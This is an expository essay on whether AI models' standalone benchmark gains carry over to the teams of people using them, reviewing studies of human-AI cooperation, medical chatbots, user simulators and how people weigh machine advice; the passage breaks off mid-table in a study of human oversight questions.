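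Human weakness can't be the main cause, because learned agents can fail with each other too. When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired agents that had learned in separate training runs, the teams scored only slightly above zero. A developer can run this test without recruiting people, and it would expose an agent whose conventions work only with its own copies. It isn't a full substitute for testing with people, because SAD+AUX does nearly as well as Other-Play with unfamiliar agents but much worse with people.

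Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, an agent that follows hand-written rules. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot and trusted it more. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 over three with SmartBot. Experienced players disliked Other-Play most, and one complained that it threw away cards despite the hints.

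This result matters to anyone who can choose whether to use the machine, although it isn't a case of a better machine making a worse team. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and looked for what predicts their preferences. Some measures taken without people, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents, predicted those preferences better than the team's final score did. AI-only tests can therefore help predict which agents people will prefer, if they measure the right things.

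All these agents are much weaker than current language models, which start out with human conventions because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, unlike the Hanabi agents that learned by self-play. But starting with human conventions doesn't guarantee that a model will keep them, since the translation programs that Lee and colleagues trained also began with ordinary English.

### How supervising a machine differs

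Research on autopilots and plant control also finds that a machine's own score can mislead, but those situations have little in common with visual dialogue, so the two bodies of evidence should be considered separately.

| | Questioning a dialogue agent | Supervising an automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| The usual AI-only test | Two programs working together | The machine working alone |
| Who has the information | The machine has the image, and the person knows what they need to find out | Both have the instruments, though the machine may process more of them |
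| Who chooses the cases | The person, by asking | The plant or the flight |
| Could the person do the task alone? | No | Usually, while their skill lasts |
| Could the person check the machine? | Only for consistency with the caption and earlier answers | Often, given time and attention |
| Who decides | The person makes the final guess | The machine acts unless the person steps in |
| Length of use | Ten games | Months or years |
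| Main causes of failure | Mismatched conventions, and questions the machine handles badly | Reliance, lapses of attention and loss of skill |

The first row limits what GuessWhich can show about benchmarks. The score that failed to predict the human result measured a team of two programs, so the questioner's progress could be mistaken for the answering model's. This can't happen on a benchmark where a model solves programming problems alone.

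The same mistake is possible whenever a developer adds a second program to the test. In the later runs of the Remote Labor Index, for example, an AI critic reviews each draft. If part of a gain in the score comes from a better critic, a client who reviews the drafts personally will not get that part. As with GuessWhich, developers can separate the two effects by changing the agent while holding the critic fixed, then changing the critic while holding the agent fixed.

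GuessWhich doesn't support Bainbridge's claim that automation weakens people. Players don't lose a skill in ten games, and they never had the skill of describing an image they couldn't see. The two problems also need different remedies. Practising by hand keeps a pilot able to fly, but GuessWhich players can't do the AI's task by hand because they can't see the image. Training the AI with more varied partners, a remedy suited to GuessWhich, would do little for a pilot who has stopped paying attention to the autopilot.

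Predictability matters in both settings. The airline crew did not expect their automatic throttle to stop controlling the speed, although it was working as designed. The Overcooked players also had wrong expectations about their agent, but they could find out sooner. A player bumps into the agent within seconds and can adjust on the next lap, whereas the crew had no such early feedback and noticed the falling speed too late. People can learn a machine's conventions if they quickly see when their expectations are wrong.

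A questioner also affects the machine's accuracy, which a supervisor seldom does. GuessWhich players asked mostly yes-or-no questions, and some typed a single word such as "people". An answerer that does well on the benchmark's questions may do better or worse on its users' questions. M, which was the same for every clerk in the letter-sorting example, can vary from user to user in a dialogue, so a real benchmark gain may fall on questions that a particular user never asks.

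### Describing pictures to people who can't see them

Das et al. and Chattopadhyay et al. both had blind users in mind. Blind people now use AI to read documents, identify objects and describe their surroundings, and their situation has features from both columns of the table. They choose the questions, and the machine has information they lack. But they also use it for everyday tasks over long periods, so over-reliance and habit matter, as they do for an operator.

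The main difficulty is checking the AI's descriptions. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling by blind and low-vision makers, summarizes research on what it calls a verification asymmetry. Blind users have developed many ways to check a description, but errors remain hard to detect without sight. Explanations meant to help them check, such as a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced the answer, are often visual themselves. Some users also misunderstand how the tools work and treat them as more reliable than they are.

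People who can't see the picture use other evidence. One participant interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement because they already knew the subject, though the system had given no sign of uncertainty. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) lists other methods: using touch or another sense, retaking the photograph from a different angle, and running it through several apps to see whether they agree.

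Agreement between two apps is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a user asks whether a stove is on, and each app is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on a wrong answer in 1% of cases, and about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If the second app makes half of the first one's errors, they agree on a wrong answer in 5% of cases, and about 5.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. The user has no easy way to measure how much the two apps' errors overlap, but holding a hand near the stove gives evidence that doesn't depend on either app.

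How much people check depends on what is at stake. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would always double-check a description of medicine. When errors occurred in less important tasks, participants often blamed themselves, for example for pointing the camera badly or having poor lighting. Without sight, it is hard to tell whether a bad photograph or the machine caused an error. People who blame themselves for the machine's errors will keep trusting it too much, even if they are generally careful.

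Trust also varies with the kind of question. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) trusted AI less to locate things than to do other tasks, and they checked its reading of text less often than its descriptions or directions. *Say It My Way* also cites earlier reports that new users of such assistants tend to trust them a lot and accept answers without checking, until they learn which errors are common.

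These interviews show how people check answers but not how often they miss an error, so we can't calculate a carry-over rate from them. A user who accepts every answer, though, is like the clerks who copied everything, so a gain in the machine's accuracy on that user's photographs and questions carries over in full.

An update may help experienced users less, or even make their results worse, if it moves an app's errors away from where they have learned to catch them, as happened in the defect-spotting game. These users may relearn where the app fails, but they have less to learn from when errors are rarer and harder to notice. Developers can help by making doubtful answers easier to recognise. *Surfacing Variations* reports that blind users became more sceptical when researchers showed them how descriptions from different models varied. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites research in which exploring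 an image by touch, layer by layer, had a similar effect.

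## Does what a model knows reach the person using it?

GuessWhich players had to get information out of a machine by asking questions. People who bring a problem to a chatbot must also put information in, because the model has only what they type to go on about their situation. Information can be lost in either direction. If a conversation loses little, or loses the same share of every model's knowledge, a better model should still make a better team. But if conversation limits how much information gets through, much of a better model's knowledge will never reach the user.

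### A benchmark turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured these losses by having people answer benchmark questions with a chatbot's help. They chose 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Workers recruited online chatted with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and most earned ten cents for each correct answer. Some answered each question on their own before using the chatbot, while others could use it from the start. The researchers disabled copying and pasting because people with a question in mind usually have no text to paste. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

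They also gave each model every question 50 times with no person involved. In one version, the model had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards. In a second, it could answer in free text, and another program identified its choice. The table uses the free-text scores.

| Subject and model | Machine alone | People alone | Team, using AI directly | Team, answering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
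| Elementary mathematics, GPT-4o | 99% | 78% | 92% | 90% |
| Elementary mathematics, Llama | 88% | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| High school mathematics, GPT-4o | 85% | 41% | 70% | 73% |
| High school mathematics, Llama | 64% | 45% | 62% | 64% |
| College mathematics, GPT-4o | 73% | 28% | 52% | 52% |
| College mathematics, Llama | 41% | 40% | 46% | 48% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 97% | 55% | 84% | 84% |
| Physics, Llama | 62% | 46% | 67% | 73% |
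| Moral reasoning, GPT-4o | 72% | 73% | 79% | 78% |
| Moral reasoning, Llama | 49% | 79% | 72% | 74% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a model working alone "fails to predict" the accuracy of a person and model working together. They partly mean that the two scores are far apart. The model's score differs from the team's by 21 percentage points on average when the model must answer with a single letter, and by 10 when it can answer in free text. About half of the error therefore comes from the test format, which a better benchmark could fix. On high school mathematics, for example, GPT-4o scores only 49% with single-letter answers, compared with 85% in free text.

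The AI's score on a particular question is also a poor predictor of the team's score on that question. The correlation is about 0.45, but it would be between 0.88 and 0.94 if adding a person changed nothing. Predictions based on both the AI's score and people's scores alone are somewhat better. They correlate with the team's score at 0.55 when people answer first and 0.63 when they use the AI directly.

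In nine of the ten comparisons in the table, people did better with GPT-4o than with Llama, and in the tenth they did equally well. Someone who used the benchmark to choose between the two would have picked the better model but overestimated its advantage. GPT-4o led by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone, but by 9 points when people used the AI directly and 5 when they answered first, which are carry-over rates of 0.36 and 0.2.

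### What went missing

Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern of a benchmark test, in which the person asks nearly the exact question, the model answers it, and the person submits that answer. To find out what went wrong in the others, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people got wrong with its help. In more than 300 such conversations, the model gave the correct answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. So in most of these failures, the person never got a correct answer from the model to accept or reject. Often the person had asked a related but different question, or left out something essential to a mathematics problem.

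People could also improve the models' answers. On some questions that a model almost never got right alone, people reached the correct answer with its help. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given that answer. In others, people rejected the model's mistake, especially with Llama. Vague questions hurt both models, but Llama made more mistakes for people to correct, which helps explain why GPT-4o's lead shrank.

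The ban on pasting probably makes the losses larger than they would be in many offices, where an employee can upload a contract and ask about it, which is close to the free-text test. But someone with chest pain has to decide what to mention.

### A higher rate from the same data

Kong and colleagues, who modelled how people combine overlapping evidence, also analysed 2,199 cases from this dataset in which people answered first and the AI gave a definite answer. GPT-4o scored 88.4% alone and 85.1% with people, while Llama scored 78.7% alone and 79.5% with people. The gap between the models was 9.7 points alone and 5.6 points with people, so about 58% of it carried over.

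The people who worked with GPT-4o had scored about 2.5 points lower on their own than those who worked with Llama. If we measure each team's gain over its members' unaided score, GPT-4o's advantage rises to 8.1 points and the carry-over rate to about 84%. This comparison is fairer because it doesn't count the lower unaided scores of the people in the GPT-4o group against the better model. In the full dataset, the same correction raises one rate from 0.2 to roughly a third and the other from 0.36 to roughly a half.

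Most of the remaining difference comes from the machine scores. When people answered first, the gap between the teams was similar in the full data (about 5 points) and the subset (5.6), but the gap between the machines was 25 points in the full data and 9.7 in the subset. Keeping only definite answers appears to remove many cases in which Llama did badly. With subjects weighted by number of answers, Llama alone scores about 66% in the full data, compared with 78.7% in the subset, while GPT-4o's score hardly changes.

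The higher rates therefore cover only conversations in which the model gave a clear answer. The lower rates also include conversations in which it never did, so they are closer to what a buyer should expect when users have to describe a problem in their own words. All the rates are imprecise. With about 1,100 cases per model, sampling error alone means the 58% could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

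Even after the model answers, people fail to use some of the information it gives them. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised the team score by 2.6 points, almost to GPT-4o's score alone. With Llama, the rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real workers. The workers could read Llama's reasoning, which the rule ignored, and this evidently helped them spot its mistakes.

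### Medical advice for the public

Losses were much larger when people asked for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

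Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, which described a patient's symptoms, habits and medical history and included some irrelevant details. They chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

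| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

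People using a model did no better than the control group. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition, and both groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

The second row of the table divides the loss into two steps. With the full scenario, the models would name a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases, but they mentioned one in only about 69 of 100 conversations. Users then named a relevant condition in fewer than 35. More was lost after the models mentioned a condition than before, whereas in ChatBench most failures on questions GPT-4o could answer occurred before it gave the right answer.

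Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. The models also sometimes gave very different advice in response to similar descriptions. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in much the same way, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

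Users had trouble choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The scoring may exaggerate how much accuracy was lost between model and user, because it counted a response as correct if any condition in it was relevant and didn't penalize wrong guesses. A user who named one condition therefore had fewer chances to be right than a model that suggested several. The course of action is a safer measure because everyone chose exactly one.

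By that measure, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 alone, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. With 600 responses per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of four or five points, so the carry-over rate may have been anywhere from zero to about 0.3. The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did, even when Bean and colleagues matched the questions to the conditions in each scenario.

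The participants were imagining an illness, and real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully or keep asking questions for longer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on medical benchmarks. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether those gains would help users or only widen the gap between how well the models do alone and how well people do with them.

### A skill of its own

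Some people get more out of a model than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tested whether this is simply because some people are better at solving problems. They analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, the same two models as in ChatBench. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together, so that getting easy questions doesn't inflate a person's estimated ability. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

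The study found that working well alone and working well with AI were distinct abilities. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses the study, the evidence for separating them is about five standard errors. People with better *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and adapt to it, did better with AI but not alone. Such a user may realise that the model hasn't been given the diagram, or that "it" in the last message could mean two things.

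People who gained more from AI on questions it could solve also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80). Copying the AI's answers helps only on the questions it can solve, so better copying doesn't fully explain their gains. The estimated benefit of AI for someone with no theory of mind is about zero, though that estimate is very imprecise.

Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 points and Llama by 23. They call this synergy, but their comparison with people alone shows only augmentation. The six-point difference between the models is close to the 5 to 9 points between the teams in ChatBench. A machine-alone score doesn't measure the user's skill, so the same model may help one office more than another. Skilled users won't necessarily gain more from an upgrade, though, because they may already have been getting most of what the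 weaker model could offer.

### Can a program play the user?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to simulate the user. This can help predict team scores only if the simulated user makes the kinds of mistakes people make.

Chang and colleagues first told GPT-4o to play a participant, without training it for the role. This simulated user made too few mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Its results correlated with real team accuracy across questions at 0.41 for people using GPT-4o and 0.39 for people using Llama. The models' free-text scores predicted team accuracy better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. Chang and colleagues then trained the simulator on real conversations covering 60% of the questions. On the remaining questions, its correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65, which is clearly better than the free-text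 score for GPT-4o and slightly better for Llama. But the training and test conversations involved the same two models, so this doesn't show that the simulator could predict how people would do with a new model.

Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. The simulated patients' success on a scenario did not predict whether real participants would succeed on it.

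Two later experiments replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a developer who changed the agent and the simulated customer at the same time could mistake an easier customer for a better agent. With real customers in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers were also a less accurate guide to the second group.

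Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more polite, gave more details at the start and complained less about errors. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Inflated scores don't distort a comparison if every agent's score rises equally, but an agent that is good at asking for missing details gains little from that skill when the customer volunteers them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

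*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine models on a mathematics problem or a document, then rated the model. They also gave simulated users profiles of the real users' knowledge, preferences and writing style. Ratings based on the simulated conversations correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for documents, at less than 3% of the cost. However, the profiles came from the real conversations, so somebody had to recruit people first. The human ratings also suggest that upgrades matter more for some tasks than others. People rated GPT-4o highest as a mathematics tutor, but rated all the models about equally for writing documents, except the two from Microsoft's Phi-3 family.

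It is also hard to tell a good simulator from a bad one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Four existing sets of checks caught at most six of the ten, and none detected when a simulated user favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they designed those checks after seeing what the others missed. When they tested six simulators against 351 real sessions, the one from SimulatorArena came closest to the reference ranking of agents, but another behaved more like the real users. The best simulator for ranking agents may therefore not be the best for finding where conversations break down.

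### An experiment across model generations

A direct test would give one task to live users and randomly assign them models from several generations, including current ones. Each model would also do the task alone, and each person would do some of it without help. Merali's experiments with professionals come closest, but the one that also scored the models working alone was too small to give a precise rate.

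The number of answers a study needs depends on how far apart the models are. If two models' scores differ by 25 points when they work alone, and teams are right about 80% of the time, around 500 answers per model would be enough to estimate the carry-over rate to within 0.2. For models 10 points apart, it would take about 3,000 answers per model, and more if each person answers several questions. A study that includes an old model therefore needs far fewer answers than one that compares only the latest releases.

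The experimenters should also record whether the model received the necessary facts, whether it gave a correct answer, and whether the person used that answer. A newer model might get missing facts through follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. A newer model might also help people choose by recommending one course of action instead of listing several.

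A study could have half the participants describe the problem to the model from memory and the other half give it the full text. If the carry-over rate is low for the first half and close to 1 for the second, the main loss occurs when people describe the problem, and models that ask better questions could reduce it. If the rate is low for both halves, people are failing to use answers they already have.

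## Do people combine well with a machine that is better than they are?

People who used GPT-4o in ChatBench did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed show the same pattern on average, across tasks as different as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. This raises the questions of why people working with a better machine do worse than the machine alone, and whether they would do better if they had a chance to learn from its mistakes.

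### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept the 74 that gave all three scores. Many of the experiments had several conditions or measures, so they yielded 370 comparisons. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, the reviewers computed a statistic called Hedges' *g*:

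g = (average team score − average baseline score) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for sample size. The baseline is people alone for augmentation and the better of the two for synergy.

Suppose unaided people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.64 then means the team averages 66.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is better than about 74% of unaided people. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

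| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the machine was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against people alone, where the machine was better | +0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

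Where people were better than the machine, the baseline for both standards is people working alone, so the +0.46 also measures how much the machine helped them. Machines that were better than their users helped more (+0.74), but those teams did worse than the machine alone.

If the last two figures in the table are on roughly the same scale, the team was 0.74 above the person and 0.54 below the machine, or nearly 60% of the way between them. Suppose people who score 60 alone always end up 60% of the way to their machine's score. With a machine that scores 70, the team scores 66, 6 points above the people and 4 below the machine. With a machine that scores 90, the team scores 78, 18 points above the people and 12 below the machine. Both gaps are three times as large with the better machine. The team's score rises by 12 points when the machine's rises by 20, so the carry-over rate is 0.6.

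Negative synergy is therefore not evidence that better machines make worse teams. When a person has to stay in charge, augmentation is the relevant measure, and it is higher with stronger machines.

But the review compares different experiments, and the tasks at which machines were better may also have been the ones people found hardest, which leaves more room for help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, and give the hotel reviews and bird photographs as examples. If so, the difference that matters between the two groups of experiments is people's skill, which replacing the machine would not change.

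### Choosing an answer and making something

About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and synergy on these tasks averaged −0.27. The 34 comparisons from tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, averaged +0.19. The interval for that second average, −0.09 to 0.48, includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

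Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work goes better because much of it is routine, so a person can supply the idea and let the machine fill in the rest. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each side in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work helps.

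In Merali's study, consultants and analysts working with AI produced worse work than the strongest models did alone, which is a reason not to count on synergy in creative work. People and AI may have done well together on the earlier creative tasks partly because generative models were then weak enough for people to improve on their output.

The results also vary widely around these averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular team. The average of +0.64 for augmentation may be too high, because they found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which the team beat unaided people. They found no such signs for synergy.

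The last of these studies appeared in mid-2023, and machines now outperform people at many more tasks. If people still use advice as they did then, a new review would include more teams in which the machine is better than the person, the kind that averaged −0.54.

### The case for letting people learn

Many of the experiments showed people an explanation of the machine's advice or the machine's confidence in it. Neither significantly affected the team's performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to study them less. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue instead that explanations did little because most participants had no chance to learn how useful the explanations were.

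They went back to the same 74 papers and recorded how each experiment was set up. In a typical experiment, people attended a single session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

Feedback and explanations could plausibly help more together than separately. Someone sorting bird photographs may notice that the machine's explanations often mention the shape of the beak. Without feedback, they can't tell whether the answers with that explanation are more likely to be right.

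| Synergy in Berger and colleagues' analysis | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Comparisons with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When the machine gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. When it gave explanations, teams with feedback were 0.60 higher than teams without it, but the interval for that difference runs from 0 to 0.94. The +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero.

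None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, and experimenters may have given it mostly in tasks where the right answer is clear and the machine's mistakes are easy to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each characteristic Vaccaro and colleagues recorded, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This check can't rule out a difference nobody recorded. The benefit could also be larger than it looks, because most of the studies with feedback reported only an average over all cases, including early ones, when people had learned little.

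Berger and colleagues call their analysis "by no means definitive". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development goes a little further in its press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, saying the reanalysis suggests that the earlier verdict was "overly pessimistic". The evidence gives more reason to test the idea than to accept it.

### How an ideal user would treat an imperfect detector

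To say that people combine badly with a machine, we need to know how well they could have done. Researchers who study alarms and warning systems can calculate this. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to operators in automated factories, cockpits and power plants, where an automatic system monitors the process and alerts the operator.

The theory treats each observer as having evidence of varying strength. When there is a fault, the evidence tends to be stronger than when there isn't, but the two ranges overlap, so no observer is always right. An observer's *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two ranges in standard deviations. Experimenters estimate it from the hit rate (how often the observer reports a real fault) and the false-alarm rate:

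d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. If both states are equally common and the observer favours neither, a d′ of 0 means 50% correct, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%.

If the machine reports the strength of its evidence and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the best possible team has

d′_T = √(d′_H² + d′_M²).

This is the formula of Steyvers and colleagues with a correlation of zero. If the machine gives only a yes-or-no answer, the person can't do quite as well, and the best strategy is to demand more evidence before contradicting it, by an amount that depends on the machine's accuracy. When both answers are equally likely to begin with, a person should overrule a machine that is right 60% of the time only if their own evidence favours the other answer by more than 1.5 to 1. The threshold rises to about 13 to 1 for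 a machine that is right 93% of the time, and 24 to 1 for one that is right 96% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with this ideal in three experiments. The 113 participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in images where the ratio was about 52 to 48. For half of the images, they first saw an automated aid's judgment. They were told that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every image they learned whether their own answer was correct. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was.

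In those two experiments, people alone were right about 84% of the time and people with the aid about 90%. The aid alone was right 93% of the time, and an ideal combination would have reached about 96%. Only one of the experiments showed people numbers for the strength of the aid's evidence, and this made no detectable difference to how much they improved.

Bartlett and McCarley also calculated how well simpler strategies would perform. On average, participants did worse than they would have by copying the aid whenever it was more accurate than they were, although in the third experiment this difference was just short of statistically credible. Their overall sensitivity was closest to that of someone who follows the aid on a random 93% of images and their own judgment on the rest. But they shifted towards the aid's answers much less than such a person would, so they were probably using a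 different strategy that led to similar sensitivity.

These results weaken the view that outcome feedback is the main thing missing from most experiments. The participants had feedback on every image, knew the aid's accuracy and practised with it on 50 images, yet they still did worse than the aid. The aid suited a test of Berger and colleagues' idea because it gave ratings but no explanations, and low ratings were the only learnable sign of its errors. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding that people use an aid poorly, in a task more like real work.

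A later experiment in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) kept the task the same and varied the machine, as a test of benchmark gains requires. People used aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance and the worst one didn't. Compared with the ideal, however, people used the 60% aid almost perfectly and the 96% aid very inefficiently.

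Ignoring advice is almost the right policy when the advice is almost worthless, but a person who keeps the same habits can become a worse user of a machine as it improves. Suppose someone overrules any machine when their own evidence favours the other answer by more than 3 to 1. That threshold is exactly right for a machine that is correct 75% of the time. With a machine that is correct 96% of the time, the same person overrules it far too often, because they should do so only when their evidence favours the other answer by more than 24 to 1.

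### About a quarter of the rational weight

Kong and colleagues estimated that ChatBench participants who answered first gave a language model 0.285 times the weight that a rational person would, with an interval from 0.246 to 0.322. A second method produced an estimate of 0.254.

The weight applies to the odds as an exponent. If a model gets a particular question right in 95% of repeated attempts, the odds that its answer is right are 19 to 1. With a weight of 0.285, those odds count as only about 2.3 to 1, as if the model were right 70% of the time. This fits with how participants followed GPT-4o in most disagreements, since odds of 2.3 to 1 outweigh a person's own hesitant answer but not a fairly confident one.

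The table shows how such a discount affects a team as its machine improves, using Kong and colleagues' formula. The worker scores 76% alone, already has a tenth of the machine's clues, and doesn't adjust for that overlap.

| Machine alone | Team, if the worker gives full weight | Team, if the worker gives 0.285 of full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| 80% | 85.1% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 91.4% | 87.2% |
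| 95% | 95.1% | 91.3% |

The worker who discounts the machine's advice does better with each improvement in the machine. Together they outperform either one alone with the two weaker machines, but do worse than the machine alone with the two stronger ones. They fall behind the machine once it reaches about 83% alone, whereas a team whose worker gives the advice full weight stays ahead of the machine until about 96%.

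The discounting worker produces the same pattern as the review of 106 experiments, with synergy when the machine is weaker than the person, a loss when it is much stronger, and more help for the person throughout. A constant habit of discounting is enough to explain this pattern without assuming, as Vaccaro and colleagues do, that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging advice, although that may also be true. The carry-over rate between the 80% and 90% machines is 0.54 for the discounting worker and 0.63 for the other worker, so the habit lowers the team score more than it reduces the share of an upgrade that carries over.

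The estimate probably overstates people's distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of a model's evidence on each question by how often it answered correctly in up to 50 attempts. Participants saw only one conversation, so they couldn't know that record. Someone who can't tell reliable answers from doubtful ones, and so gives them all the same moderate weight, would also appear to give the reliable ones too little weight. Showing people the model's record on similar questions would help researchers tell whether they distrust the model or just don't know when it is reliable.

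The participants were also online workers answering test questions, and experts may behave differently. Kong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that AI predictions may not improve expert radiologists' work. They suggest that data from that experiment would allow the same estimate for doctors.

If people always discounted a machine's confidence by the same amount, a developer could compensate by making the machine overstate it. For someone with a weight of 0.285 to treat an answer as 80% likely, the machine would have to display about 99% confidence. Its stated probabilities would be less accurate, yet the team could do better, so a benchmark that rewards accurate probabilities would give the worse partner a higher score. This would work only if the discount stayed the same. Users who noticed that answers marked "99% sure" were often wrong would discount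 the machine's confidence further, and users who took the figure literally would stop checking the answers.

### Help that hides the machine's errors

Two studies from 2026 found that people followed machines too readily. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people answer the kinds of questions that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether a plan for a household robot is dangerous or whether a model is lying in a conversation. Sampura Research led the study, and its many co-authors include one from Stanford University and one from the UK AI Security Institute.

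The suite had 3,957 questions. Some people answered without help. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short justification, in random order and without the model's top choice marked. A third group worked with Google's Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

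| Questions | People without help | People with Sonnet's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those that Sonnet gets right alone | about 76% | about 84% |
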